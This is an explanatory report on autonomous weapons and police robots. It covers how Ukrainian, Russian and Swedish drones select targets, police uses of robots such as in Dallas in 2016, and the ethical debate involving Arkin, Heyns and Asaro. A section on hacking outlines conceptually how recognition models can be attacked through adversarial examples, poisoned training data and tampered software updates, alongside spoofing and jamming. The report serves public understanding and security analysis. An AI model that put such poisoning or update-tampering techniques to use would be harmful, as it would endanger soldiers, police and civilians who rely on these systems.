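# Automated systems in war and policing, and the risk of their being hacked

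## What is being handed to machines, and what counts as hacking them

Armed forces and police departments are handing machines work that soldiers and officers used to do, such as finding targets, patrolling, disarming bombs, identifying suspects and, in some cases, applying force. Armies have had munitions that search for radars since the 1990s, and police have long sent robots towards suspected bombs, but the range of tasks and the number of machines have grown more recently.

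People disagree about this on two grounds. One is whether a machine can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one, and whether anybody should leave that decision to it even if it can. The other is security. Unlike a rifle, these machines run on software, depend on sensors and often need a radio link, and an outsider can interfere with any of them. Somebody could believe that a machine would use force more carefully than a frightened young recruit and still refuse to arm it, because an outsider might take control of it.

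Either way, the answer depends on how much a given system does without a person. Calling it a "drone" reveals very little about that, because some drones need a pilot at the controls throughout, while others need a person only to launch them.

### From remote control to autonomous attack

Remotely operated systems are at one end of the scale. A person controls their movements and use of force from a distance. Most bomb-disposal robots work this way, according to *Regulating Police Robots*, a survey by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari from the Policing Project at New York University's law school. Pilots in Ukraine also fly small attack drones this way, using the view from an onboard camera. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, reports that even Ukraine's June 2025 Spider Web operation, which sent more than 100 of these drones against Russian air bases, relied heavily on human direction.

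A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, suspects or places to patrol and leaves the decision to a person. A police licence-plate reader, for example, matches a plate against a list, and an officer decides whether to stop the car. Military systems attempt more complex tasks. Several Ukrainian units are testing SPECTR, which analyses battlefield data, tries to anticipate Russian moves and drafts options for commanders, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* (October 2026).

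A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, though it may steer itself to them. Ukraine uses attack drones with this ability, which engineers call terminal guidance. The operator marks a vehicle, and software keeps the drone on course for the last stretch even if the radio link fails. The Decoder compares the version sold by the drone-software company Auterion to a "fire and forget" missile.

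An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, or explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* notes that the Harpy can detect and attack radars whose positions nobody knew at launch. Its crew knows what kind of target it will hit, but not which one or exactly when. Such weapons remove the "human in the loop", the requirement that a person authorise each use of force.

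The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons makes much the same distinctions. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and the Turkish broadcaster A News points out that some autonomous weapons contain none. Early loitering munitions needed little more than a receiver because, as Defence Redefined explains, they could home only on things that gave off a signal, such as radars. Newer ones carry sensors that let them look for other kinds of target, which widens the range of things they can attack, including by mistake.

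In practice the categories overlap. Isaacs and colleagues describe several intermediate stages of autonomy in police robots. A remotely controlled robot may stop itself before it hits a wall or help the operator grip an object. Another may travel on its own to a place the operator names while the operator watches, and a third may carry out a general goal unsupervised. The same robot can work in all of these ways at different times.

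With weapons, the difficulty is deciding whether a person "selected" the target. An expert interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes an operator who guides a drone to the target's area and then loses contact, after which the drone searches for the target and identifies it alone. The operator knew the target was there, but software found it, and if the software found the wrong truck, the operator never selected that truck. Outsiders can seldom settle such cases because, according to A News, public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

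### What armies use and what they are testing

Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister, says drones carry out about 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Those missions include hauling supplies and evacuating people. Neither figure measures autonomy, and the mission count includes trips by remotely operated carts carrying ammunition.

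*Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* (Defense Daily, September 2026) gives a more relevant number. The tenfold figure comes from the defence ministry and Brave1, the state's defence-technology accelerator, so it is a claim by one of the combatants, and it doesn't show how many strikes there were. In the ministry's trials of the guidance, each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and then hit it.

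The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the drone's onboard computer compares camera images with examples people loaded beforehand, then adjusts the motors or control surfaces to keep the drone pointed at the match. He added that the computer does not understand the situation as an operator would. The main reason for fitting drones with this system is jamming, which drowns out radio or satellite signals.

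Russia is moving the same way, though the evidence is thinner. A Ukrainian air force colonel quoted by Adevărul says that Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 attack drones carry machine vision for recognising and following targets, but that the extent of Russian use is hard to judge. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* that AI-equipped drones already strike Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv. He adds that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. Ukraine has gun turrets that use computer vision to find and shoot down incoming drones, and its air force claims several interceptions. These turrets may be just as autonomous as a drone that looks for vehicles with people in them, but they raise fewer moral questions because they fire at unmanned aircraft.

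Drone swarms are currently less capable than the excitement about them suggests. A swarm usually means at least three drones that coordinate with one another without a person directing each. The Cipher Brief, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Ukrainian units have used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones in each group. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that the software determines which drone attacks first and when. This is a much more limited task than choosing whom to attack. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief that the components exist but have not yet been combined into a true swarm, which would have to adapt as the battlefield changed. Mike Studeman, a retired American rear admiral, agreed that complex operations are probably still out of reach.

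But one operator can already direct several strikes at once. In a live-fire test in Florida in January 2026, one person assigned objectives to three drones and authorised their attacks, and the drones flew to and struck three separate targets, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. This is the company's own account, and Auterion (2026) adds that members of the US armed forces watched. The system looks semi-autonomous from this description, since a person approved the strikes. That approval doesn't establish how much attention the operator could give each of three targets, let alone each of thirty.

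A Swedish trial in the same month went further. It was part of ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition), a programme of the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. Scaleout Systems supplied the onboard AI. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) reports that the company grew out of the university and won a place in a NATO innovation programme. People set the mission's limits in advance, and one of them pressed a button to start it. The drone then scouted a snow-covered test range for about 200 seconds, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* puts the whole mission at under 320 seconds. A pilot stood by with a live connection throughout and, according to TechRadar, never stepped in.

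The drone operated as an autonomous weapon under the definition above for those five minutes, because no person selected the vehicle. But the connection stayed up, so the trial did not test how the drone would behave if cut off under attack, and a military vehicle is easier to find on a test range than in combat. BAE's release about the event does not mention the strike, and Tom's Hardware points out that no army has ordered the system or used it in combat.

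Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how a drone chose its target in another strike demonstration at Karlskoga, in Sweden, which Tom's Hardware treats as separate from the ALMA flight. The drone's camera model looked for missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. The software gave each detection a weighted score, using criteria that people could configure for the mission, and targeted the one with the highest score. If something with a higher score came into view, the software could switch to it without human approval. If the drone lost sight of its target, it flew to the last known position and looked again. People had decided which kinds of target were worth destroying, but the software identified which objects in view were of those kinds, and a mistake in identification could kill the wrong people.

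### What police departments use

The law on force is stricter for police than for soldiers. Soldiers in an armed conflict may attack lawful targets, including enemy fighters who pose no immediate danger, as long as they distinguish civilians from those targets, take precautions and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. International standards allow police to use lethal force only as a last resort against a grave threat, usually an immediate threat to someone's life.

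It follows that a machine suited to one setting may be quite unsuited to the other. A list of vehicle types worth destroying makes some sense in a war, and police have no equivalent. Most of what they have given to machines is watching, searching and paperwork:

| Task | What the machine does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb disposal | A wheeled or tracked robot approaches and handles the device | Drives the robot and works its arm |
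| Searching dangerous places | A four-legged "robot dog" carries cameras inside and may open doors | Steers it or gives it a destination |
| Answering emergency calls | A drone flies to the scene and streams video | Controls it from an operations centre and briefs officers |
| Patrol | A ground robot or drone follows a route and records | Sets the route, and may or may not watch |
| Licence-plate and face recognition | Software compares an image with stored records | Decides whether to stop or question somebody |
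| Crime prediction | Software ranks places or people by risk, using past records | Decides where to send officers |
| Report writing | A language model drafts a report, often from body-camera audio | Corrects it and signs it |

Isaacs and colleagues found some odder uses abroad, including robots that looked for smokers in Singapore and robots that enforced a pandemic curfew in Tunisia. Police robots come closest to working alone when they patrol. In the best-known attempt, New York put a 400-pound robot in the Times Square subway station for half of 2023. Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* reports that observers rarely saw it leave its charging pad or move without a human companion. The city did not bring it back after the pilot.

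Police rarely use robots to apply force, and in the known American cases people operated them remotely. In 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman after negotiations broke down. A grand jury later found the decision justified. In Lubbock, Texas, in 2024, officers used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself, then drove it on top of him when he ran out. In both cases, a person chose the target and the moment. San Francisco approved lethal force by officer-controlled robots in 2022, but reversed the decision after a public outcry.

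It is hard to establish how many departments own such machines. *The next drone threat won't look like the last*, an article by Idan in the police trade press, reports that 76% of American public safety agencies operate drones and another 17% plan to. The article presents a drone-detection product from the company Wrap Technologies, and Idan does not say beside the figure who did the counting. The figure also does not cover ground robots or software. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project told Governing that robots and drones are quickly becoming mainstream policing tools, but this is an informed impression, not an independent count. Firmer numbers exist for single programmes. Chula Vista, California, began sending drones from the roof of its police headquarters to emergency calls in 2018 and had recorded more than 16,000 responses by 2023.

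Most police machines are either remotely operated or advisory. Arguments about police robots that use force autonomously are mostly about the future, whereas such weapons have existed in war for decades, as the Harpy shows. Advisory software can still do serious harm. For example, a false match can send armed officers to confront an innocent person.

### Four kinds of hacking

For these machines, hacking is best understood broadly as any unauthorised interference with a system, not just breaking into a computer. Security specialists call all the points where an outsider could interfere with a system its attack surface. A drone's attack surface includes its camera, its antenna and the factory that built it.

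A small drone that watches a road for armed men might have a camera, a satellite-navigation receiver, a radio link to its pilot, and a recognition model that its maker updates every month.

An outsider might take control of a drone. The drone then follows the intruder's commands to fly, film or land as if they came from the pilot. If it carries a weapon, the intruder may control that too. Some police forces use a version of this against hostile drones. Idan lists taking over a drone's radio control and bringing it down safely among the non-lethal ways to stop one, where the law permits it.

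The outsider might instead leave the pilot in control and feed the drone's sensors false information. Spoofing, which means sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine, could make the drone miscalculate its position by a kilometre. An altered pattern on a lorry's roof could make the recognition model classify the lorry as something else. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

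Attackers who corrupt the software or data do so earlier, perhaps long before take-off. They can tamper with the training images so that the model learns to overlook one kind of vehicle (data poisoning), or insert malicious code into the maker's monthly update (a supply-chain attack). Every drone that installs the update then has the same fault (a shared compromise). Scaleout advertises the ability to send new models to entire swarms without manual intervention. This is useful when the enemy changes its camouflage, but it could also deliver a tampered model.

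The crudest option is to disable the drone. Jamming cuts it off from its pilot or its satellites. On the Ukrainian front, Russian jamming makes drones veer off course or fall out of the sky (Fortune, 2025). Shining a laser into the camera can also end the mission. The people who relied on the drone then no longer know what is on the road, even though the attacker has not taken control of the drone.

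Accidents differ from hacks, even when the results look the same. According to Governing, a San Francisco police robot dropped some antiquated grenades in 2011 and ran over them; none exploded, and nothing in the story involves an outsider. If one had exploded, investigators would have had to work out whether the cause was a fault, a clumsy operator or an intruder, and a damaged robot may not hold enough evidence to settle the question. Armies also have reasons to claim hacks they did not carry out and to deny those they suffered. Evidence of hacking therefore comes in three grades: a flaw that researchers demonstrate in a laboratory, an attack that one side claims, and an intrusion that the victim or an independent investigator confirms.

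## The case for automating force and police work

People who favour automation mostly argue that it saves the lives of soldiers and police officers and, if the machines are good enough, of civilians and suspects too. Some of the benefit comes from keeping officers and soldiers at a distance, which remotely operated machines already do. The rest depends on machines that act without waiting for a person. Supporters often fail to separate the two, although the evidence for the benefit of distance is much better.

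### Speed, numbers and soldiers' lives

A missile heading for a ship may not leave a person enough time to look at a screen, understand it and press a button. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can therefore search for a threat, track it, fire and check the result by itself. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology gives the gun as an example of existing autonomy. Like Ukraine's anti-drone turrets, it mostly shoots at incoming weapons.

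Large numbers of machines make the time problem worse. In *Policing Police Robots*, an article mainly about law enforcement, the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh notes that a person overseeing dozens of military robots may have time for a veto at most. She adds that the robots would not improve efficiency if each needed its own operator.

Cost gives armies a reason to use large numbers of drones. According to The Week's *A killer robot revolution*, an Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone costs about $35,000, while the American interceptors used to shoot it down cost between $4 million and $12 million each. One interceptor costs as much as roughly 110 to 340 drones. Most of the drones never reach their targets, but successive waves have badly depleted American interceptor stocks. An army that responds with its own cheap drones needs a great many, and would soon struggle to find a pilot for each.

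A simpler argument is that automation protects soldiers. Ukrainian ground robots clear mines and fire machine guns, and one commander called his "a hunk of iron" that does a job soldiers used to do. Strikes from a distance also reduce the risk to pilots and aircrews, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). But a soldier who steers a robot from a bunker is just as safe as one who lets it steer itself. Autonomy makes soldiers safer only where remote control fails, for example because of jamming, or where there are too few operators.

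### Arkin's argument that machines could behave better

Arkin makes the more ambitious claim that autonomous weapons could eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do. Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint and doesn't stop. A soldier who holds fire may die if the car contains a bomb, so he may shoot a family whose brakes have failed. A robot can wait, because if the car does contain a bomb, the army loses a robot rather than a soldier.

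Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, published in 2010, builds on this thought. His argument has roughly these premises:

1. Soldiers regularly break the laws of war, and training hasn't stopped them.
2. Much of this misconduct comes from fear, anger, stress and the wish for revenge.
3. Engineers can build a machine that has none of these feelings and no need to protect itself.
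4. Such a machine, with better sensors and more data, will be able to tell lawful targets from civilians at least as well as a soldier can.
5. Engineers can turn the laws of war into limits that the machine reliably obeys.
6. If a machine obeys the law better than soldiers do and still accomplishes the mission, using it will save civilians, and armies ought to use it.

Everything here except the final "ought" is empirical, though some of the premises concern machines that nobody has built.

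Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Troops may well have under-reported their own misconduct. However, the 10% covers kicking somebody or needlessly damaging property, so it doesn't measure how often soldiers kill unlawfully, which is what matters most for an armed robot.

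The survey also found that angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically. Arkin cites another human failing, scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. He believes it contributed to the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Yet Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes includes unclear orders, the lack of a clearly defined enemy and pressure from above for a high body count. Using machines that feel no fear does not address these causes. Some forces also kill civilians deliberately because they think it useful, and a commander who wants this done might find that a robot will obey more readily than a conscript. Arkin acknowledges the objection that armies may not want robots that are allowed to refuse orders.

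He acknowledged that engineers still had to find ways to recognise civilians, identify people who were out of the fight because they were wounded or surrendering, and translate treaties into something a computer could apply. His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. The weapons now in use differ from the ones he had in mind. The Week reports that in August 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians outside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and that observers believe, but have not confirmed, that AI guided it throughout.

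The moral step is harder to dismiss than it may seem. Arkin compares the robot with the soldiers it would replace, many of whom are young, exhausted and frightened. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, had argued that armies fighting in cities had a moral duty to use precision-guided munitions. Arkin asks why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to a robot that had proved more careful than troops. The philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the theory behind calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but he still thinks it is strong enough to justify a ban.

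Arkin's conclusion is also narrower than people who use his argument tend to suggest. He expected machines to outperform soldiers only in tightly limited situations, working alongside troops in wars between states, and "not soon and not easily". He thought a ban was premature and probably unenforceable, but he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. An army does not meet his conditions if it fields such a weapon without comparing its conduct with that of soldiers.

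He also assumes the robot still obeys the side that built it. He lists cybersecurity among the objections and says he answers it in other writings.

### What the Pentagon has put in writing

The US military's argument for automation rests more on speed than on mercy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg News saw the document, which is unclassified but unpublished, and NDTV carried the report.

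A new chapter on the future contrasts current practice, "in which a human initiates actions", with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would be a real change, because a strike that needs a person's approval doesn't happen if she is busy or unsure, whereas a machine she only monitors may carry on unless she intervenes. But an "action" could also be something like redirecting a camera. The passages Bloomberg quoted don't make clear how far the drafters meant to go, though the drafters write that the speed of future warfare, together with rivals' progress in AI, may require "completely autonomous systems".

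The drafters admit that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires clear ethical guidelines, which the doctrine doesn't supply. They also caution against depending too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keep commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A separate presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. At the time of Bloomberg's report, that policy required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a looser standard than requiring human approval.

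Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a person is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the new chapter, which concerns later systems, because the official described only current practice and did not promise that it would last.

The revision also has new material on reducing harm to civilians. It came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Several targeting experts hope that more automation would catch mistakes, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. That is a good argument for decision-support systems, but not for removing the person who reviews their warnings.

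On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces, and that Hegseth presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. The Pentagon has 11 combatant commands and last added one, for space, in 2019.

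Hegseth was mainly complaining about how slowly the Pentagon develops and buys equipment. He said that war was changing faster than "the process to support it". An army could speed up its purchasing and still have a person approve every strike. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), he wants a mix of expensive weapons and large numbers of cheap ones. Realistic exercises and, when possible, combat would be used to decide which to expand rapidly. Deployment is therefore part of the testing in this plan, whereas Arkin wanted proof of lawful behaviour before deployment.

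The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial operations. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, though the memo also states that the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. The approved mission is to build affordable unmanned systems in quantity while "winning the cost exchange". Apart from the words "autonomous warfare", the mission does not address which decisions a machine may take.

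### Why police might want robots

For policing, the argument starts with self-defence. American courts ask whether a reasonable officer on the scene would have used the same force, and they allow generously for fear and split-second choices. As Joh explains, courts often defer to an officer who believed his life was in danger, even if he was wrong.

An officer a mile away has no such fear. A robot facing a man with a knife can back off, wait for a negotiator or let the man stab it. Joh reasons that if the law treats robots as property, they should not be allowed to defend themselves against people. Courts might also accept fewer excuses for force by a machine that feels neither fear nor anger. Both the officer and the suspect could then be safer, if the suspect isn't threatening anybody else.

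Defenders also like that robots can record everything. A continuous recording would help investigators reconstruct a shooting and might protect an officer from a false complaint. But it helps the public only if somebody releases it. Joh describes how departments bought body cameras before writing rules for them, so Seattle posted footage from its pilot program on YouTube while other departments released nothing without a court order.

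Supporters also hope a machine would apply the same rules to everyone. Officers have wide discretion over whom to stop, and it's hard to know when prejudice has influenced them. Software would at least apply its instructions consistently. But if it sends patrols wherever police made arrests before, the same neighbourhoods get more patrols and therefore more arrests. Joh adds that a robot with less discretion than an officer might punish every minor offence in places that already have aggressive policing. Residents there might reasonably prefer an officer who sometimes overlooks them.

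Automation could also help police departments that can't fill their vacancies. Joh reported in 2016 that one company offered a patrolling security robot for $7 an hour. Such a robot saves money only if it can work unaccompanied, and the New York subway robot rarely moved without a human companion.

### Dallas, 2016

Defenders of police robots often cite a shooting in Dallas. On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran, opened fire on police at the end of a protest against police killings. He killed five officers and wounded nine more officers and two civilians, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). Police cornered him on the second floor of a community college, where a hallway about 30 feet long separated him from the tactical team.

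Officers negotiated with Johnson for hours. Police Chief David Brown told reporters that Johnson asked how many people he had killed and said he wanted to kill more, and that the talks broke down into gunfire (The Texas Tribune, *Police Use of Robot to Kill Dallas Suspect Unprecedented, Experts Say*, 2016). Body-camera footage that became public in 2021 shows an officer worrying that Johnson's bullets were going through the thin walls. The team considered a heavy rifle but feared hitting people elsewhere in the building. They rejected an assault through the ceiling because it would endanger the officers carrying it out.

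Instead they fixed about a pound of C-4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to Johnson by remote control and detonated the charge, killing him. It was the first time American police had used a robot to kill somebody. Brown said he had seen "no other option". KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) quotes him as saying that it posed no ethical dilemma for him and that he would do it again to save his officers.

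In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers, but its decision did not settle whether other departments should copy them. The authorities withheld ballistic reports and transcripts of the negotiations, and CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* noted that little more was known about the decision to use the robot.

Dallas is a strong example of how a robot can protect officers by keeping them at a distance. Johnson had already killed five people and was still shooting, and the other plans that police considered would have endangered officers or bystanders. The robot allowed police to kill him without sending an officer down the hallway. The case doesn't support autonomy, because people controlled the robot throughout, and it doesn't fit the hope that robots will make killing unnecessary. DW reported that some civil liberties advocates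 were worried about the precedent.

### The cost of refusing, and the cost of making force easy

Refusing to automate can also get people killed. If a police department sends an officer down a hallway when it could have sent a robot, the officer may die. If Arkin's careful machine is ever built, an army that leaves it in storage would be accepting civilian deaths it could have prevented. An army that insists on human approval may also lose engagements to an enemy that doesn't, and its own civilians may be harmed as a result. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared military AI to running with scissors in a CNN report that ABC17 News carried. He said a country has to decide how fast it will run, or how fast it "can afford not to".

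This argument is sound only if the machine works reliably. Robots that police departments already own make officers safer now. The civilians whom a lawful autonomous weapon might spare are still hypothetical, so they can't count for much against the people whom an unreliable one might kill this year.

Critics reply that risk to the user helps restrain the use of force. A president who expects none of his own troops to die may start a war he would otherwise have avoided, and a police chief may send an armed robot where she would have told officers to wait. If robots halved the number of people hurt in each police confrontation, but police started three times as many confrontations because they were safer, total injuries would rise by half. Arkin lists a lower threshold for going to war among the objections to his own proposal. He also worries that killing from a distance, as drone crews in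 Nevada did, becomes "numbed killing".

Armed police robots are too rare for anyone to have measured this effect. Tasers are the nearest comparison Joh offers. Police departments often presented them as a gentler substitute for guns, yet at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents in which American police used them. Whether Tasers saved lives overall also depends on how many of those people officers would otherwise have shot, and how many they would only have talked to.

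## The case against letting machines decide on force

People oppose letting machines decide on force for different reasons. Some expect autonomous weapons to break the laws of war because software will misread sensor data. Others would object even if the software never made a mistake, because they believe that only a person may decide to kill somebody. Policing adds a further problem, since officers are allowed to use force only when gentler methods won't work, and a machine might be unable to try those methods. A better classifier might satisfy only the critics who worry about mistakes.

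### A wounded man with a rifle

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians, weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. It also protects enemy fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape.

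Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to meet these duties, partly because they cannot understand subtle clues to what people intend.

An autonomous drone hunting infantry in a village that enemy troops are abandoning might find a man in enemy uniform slumped against a wall with a rifle beside him. The software correctly detects a person, a uniform and a rifle. But the man has a bullet in his thigh and is close to passing out, so the law protects him, and none of those detections shows it. If his arm then moves, he could be reaching for the rifle or pressing on the wound.

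A fighter's legal status depends on whether he can still fight and whether he means to, and neither has a fixed appearance. Engineers could train the software to recognise blood, bandages and raised hands, but that would help only in part. A soldier on the spot could also shout at the fighter and see what he does.

Now a woman runs out of a house to drag him indoors. An attack would have to justify the risk to her, and killing a man who can't fight achieves almost nothing. If he were aiming a missile at a convoy, the attack might be justified. The value of an attack depends on what the commander is trying to achieve that day, and no camera can detect that. If jamming has cut the drone's radio link, no human can call off the attack when she appears.

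Supporters of autonomy can answer part of this fairly well. The law permits attacks on enemy fighters but rarely requires them, so engineers could make the drone spare anybody who is lying down or not holding a weapon. It would then spare the wounded man without understanding anything about him. Enemy soldiers would soon learn to lie down when they heard a drone, and commanders would want to loosen the rule, but an army could choose to accept that military disadvantage. The comparison with a soldier on the spot is also a little unfair, because a pilot watching through the drone's camera can't shout at the man either.

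The law places duties on people, not weapons, and a commander can fulfil many of them by choosing where to use the machine. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, for example, will seldom encounter a wounded person. The legal argument is therefore strong against weapons that target people where civilians live, and much weaker against weapons that attack missiles or radars. It also depends on how well the software performs. Human Rights Watch gives no error rates, and its claim about what machines cannot understand may be less true of later machines. It adds that opaque and unpredictable systems would make it hard to hold operators or developers accountable, a problem that would remain even if errors became rare.

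### Whether it matters that the machine doesn't understand killing

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016. He argued in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that a person should make the decision to kill and bear the weight of having made it. He would have objected even to a drone that spared every wounded man and every civilian. The International Committee of the Red Cross has taken a similar view, that how the decision to kill somebody is made matters as well as the result. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York, argued in the Red Cross's journal in 2012 that people have a duty not to hand this decision to an automated process.

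One argument against letting machines decide on force is that killing a person can be justified only if somebody recognises what he will lose and judges that the reasons are good enough. Software that fires when a match passes some threshold makes no such judgement. It handles a man in the same way as a fuel tank, so on this view killing him this way wrongs him even if he was a lawful target.

Suppose, for example, that a computer program convicted fewer innocent people than judges do. A man it sentenced to death without anybody looking at his case would still have a complaint, and showing him the program's accuracy figures would not answer it.

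The obvious objection is that artillery shells and mines don't understand killing either. A crew firing a shell from 20 kilometres away may know nothing about the people in the trench they are targeting. Understanding also doesn't make a killer respectful, because a soldier may know exactly what he is taking from his victim and still hate him.

Defenders of the dignity argument reply that an officer who shells a trench has decided to kill the people in it at that moment, and the shell only carries out her decision. With an autonomous weapon, she lets software decide whether a particular man dies. Mines are a poor counterexample, since a mine also "selects" its victim through a crude sensor and most states have joined a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. However, states banned those mines mainly because they go on killing civilians long after a war, so the treaty is weak evidence that people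 share Heyns's view of dignity.

The reply works better for some autonomous weapons than for others. An officer who sends a drone to attack soldiers in one trench during the next five minutes has decided almost as much as the artillery officer did. If she sends it to search a whole district for six hours, she has decided very little about anybody it kills. The dignity argument is therefore a good reason to limit how long and how widely a weapon may search, but a weaker reason to ban every weapon that selects its own target. It also counts against some attacks that involve no autonomy, such as shelling a town without caring who is there.

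Heyns's principle could also lead to more deaths, since it would forbid the use of even Arkin's careful machine. The civilians who died as a result would have dignity too, though someone could still sincerely believe the principle was right.

Campaigners tend to present dignity and civilian protection together. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots before a treaty conference in November, Human Rights Watch (2026) listed unlawful killings, biased algorithms and weaker accountability among the dangers. In the same statement, Stop Killer Robots' director warned of harm to "human dignity and civilian protection". Pairing the two aims makes sense while the weapons are unreliable, but they would conflict if a weapon did protect civilians better.

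### Why police force is harder to automate

Under the last-resort rule, police force depends on a person's intentions far more than force in war does. Heyns held that officers may take a life only to protect a life, so they must judge what a person is about to do and whether anything short of lethal force would stop him. He also argued that armed police robots would need new rules on the use of force, as Asaro (2016) notes in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, a draft paper on a hypothetical automated police officer.

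Asaro grants that engineers can already build a machine that aims and fires a gun with some accuracy. It is far harder to build one that fires only when necessary, at the right person and with no more force than the threat requires. The machine would have to judge whether someone can do harm and intends to, and people make those judgements using a great deal of social knowledge that nobody has written down. Asaro lists people who may need special consideration, including children, deaf people, people with mental illness and people who use canes or prosthetic limbs.

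A rule that counts ignored orders would treat a man as dangerous if he kept holding a kitchen knife after three shouted orders to drop it. If he is deaf, he hasn't refused anything, and an officer who noticed his hearing aid might put down her own weapon and gesture. A program could check for hearing aids, but the next man might speak no English, and another might be holding the knife because he was cooking when the police came in.

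Arkin's point that a robot can risk waiting is a good reason to send one in before an officer, but not much of a reason to arm it. If a suspect threatens somebody else, that person may die while the robot waits, so somebody has to judge what the suspect intends. "Last resort" also means that police have tried the alternatives or have good reason to think they would fail. In Dallas, people negotiated with Micah Johnson for hours before they used the robot. A machine that can't negotiate can't determine whether negotiation has failed, but a person negotiating through a remotely operated robot can.

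Asaro has another objection, which applies even to software that follows its rules perfectly. He argues that federal, state and local laws in the United States all fall short of international standards on police force, so a robot that applied them exactly would be dangerous. He also rejects Arkin's test for soldiers as a standard for police robots, because he considers the present conduct of American police a "terrifying" low bar. Even if a robot shot fewer people without good cause than a department's officers did, Asaro would still think it shot too many.

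His paper argues about a machine that nobody has built, and he wrote it before language models could converse fluently. A newer machine might well talk to the man with the knife, but it is less clear that it would understand him well enough to decide that talking had failed, and an error could kill him.

### The worry about overuse, and Haiti's explosive drones

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has a more immediate concern about robots that police operate remotely. Stanley (2016), in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, accepts that police may sometimes be justified in killing with one, possibly in Dallas. His main fear is that they will do it too often, because robots make deadly force easier and less risky for officers. He thinks cases like Dallas are far outnumbered by confrontations in which a robot would be convenient but police should not use one.

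Stanley expects tear gas and Tasers to be the worst temptation, because officers think less is at stake and may use them in a riot, where it is hard to pick out the right person. A remote operator also sees and hears less than an officer in the room, so he may use force on the wrong person. Stanley also mentions the risk of hackers. His argument does not depend on autonomy, since he treats force by fully autonomous police robots as a separate issue that the country is "far from ready to contemplate".

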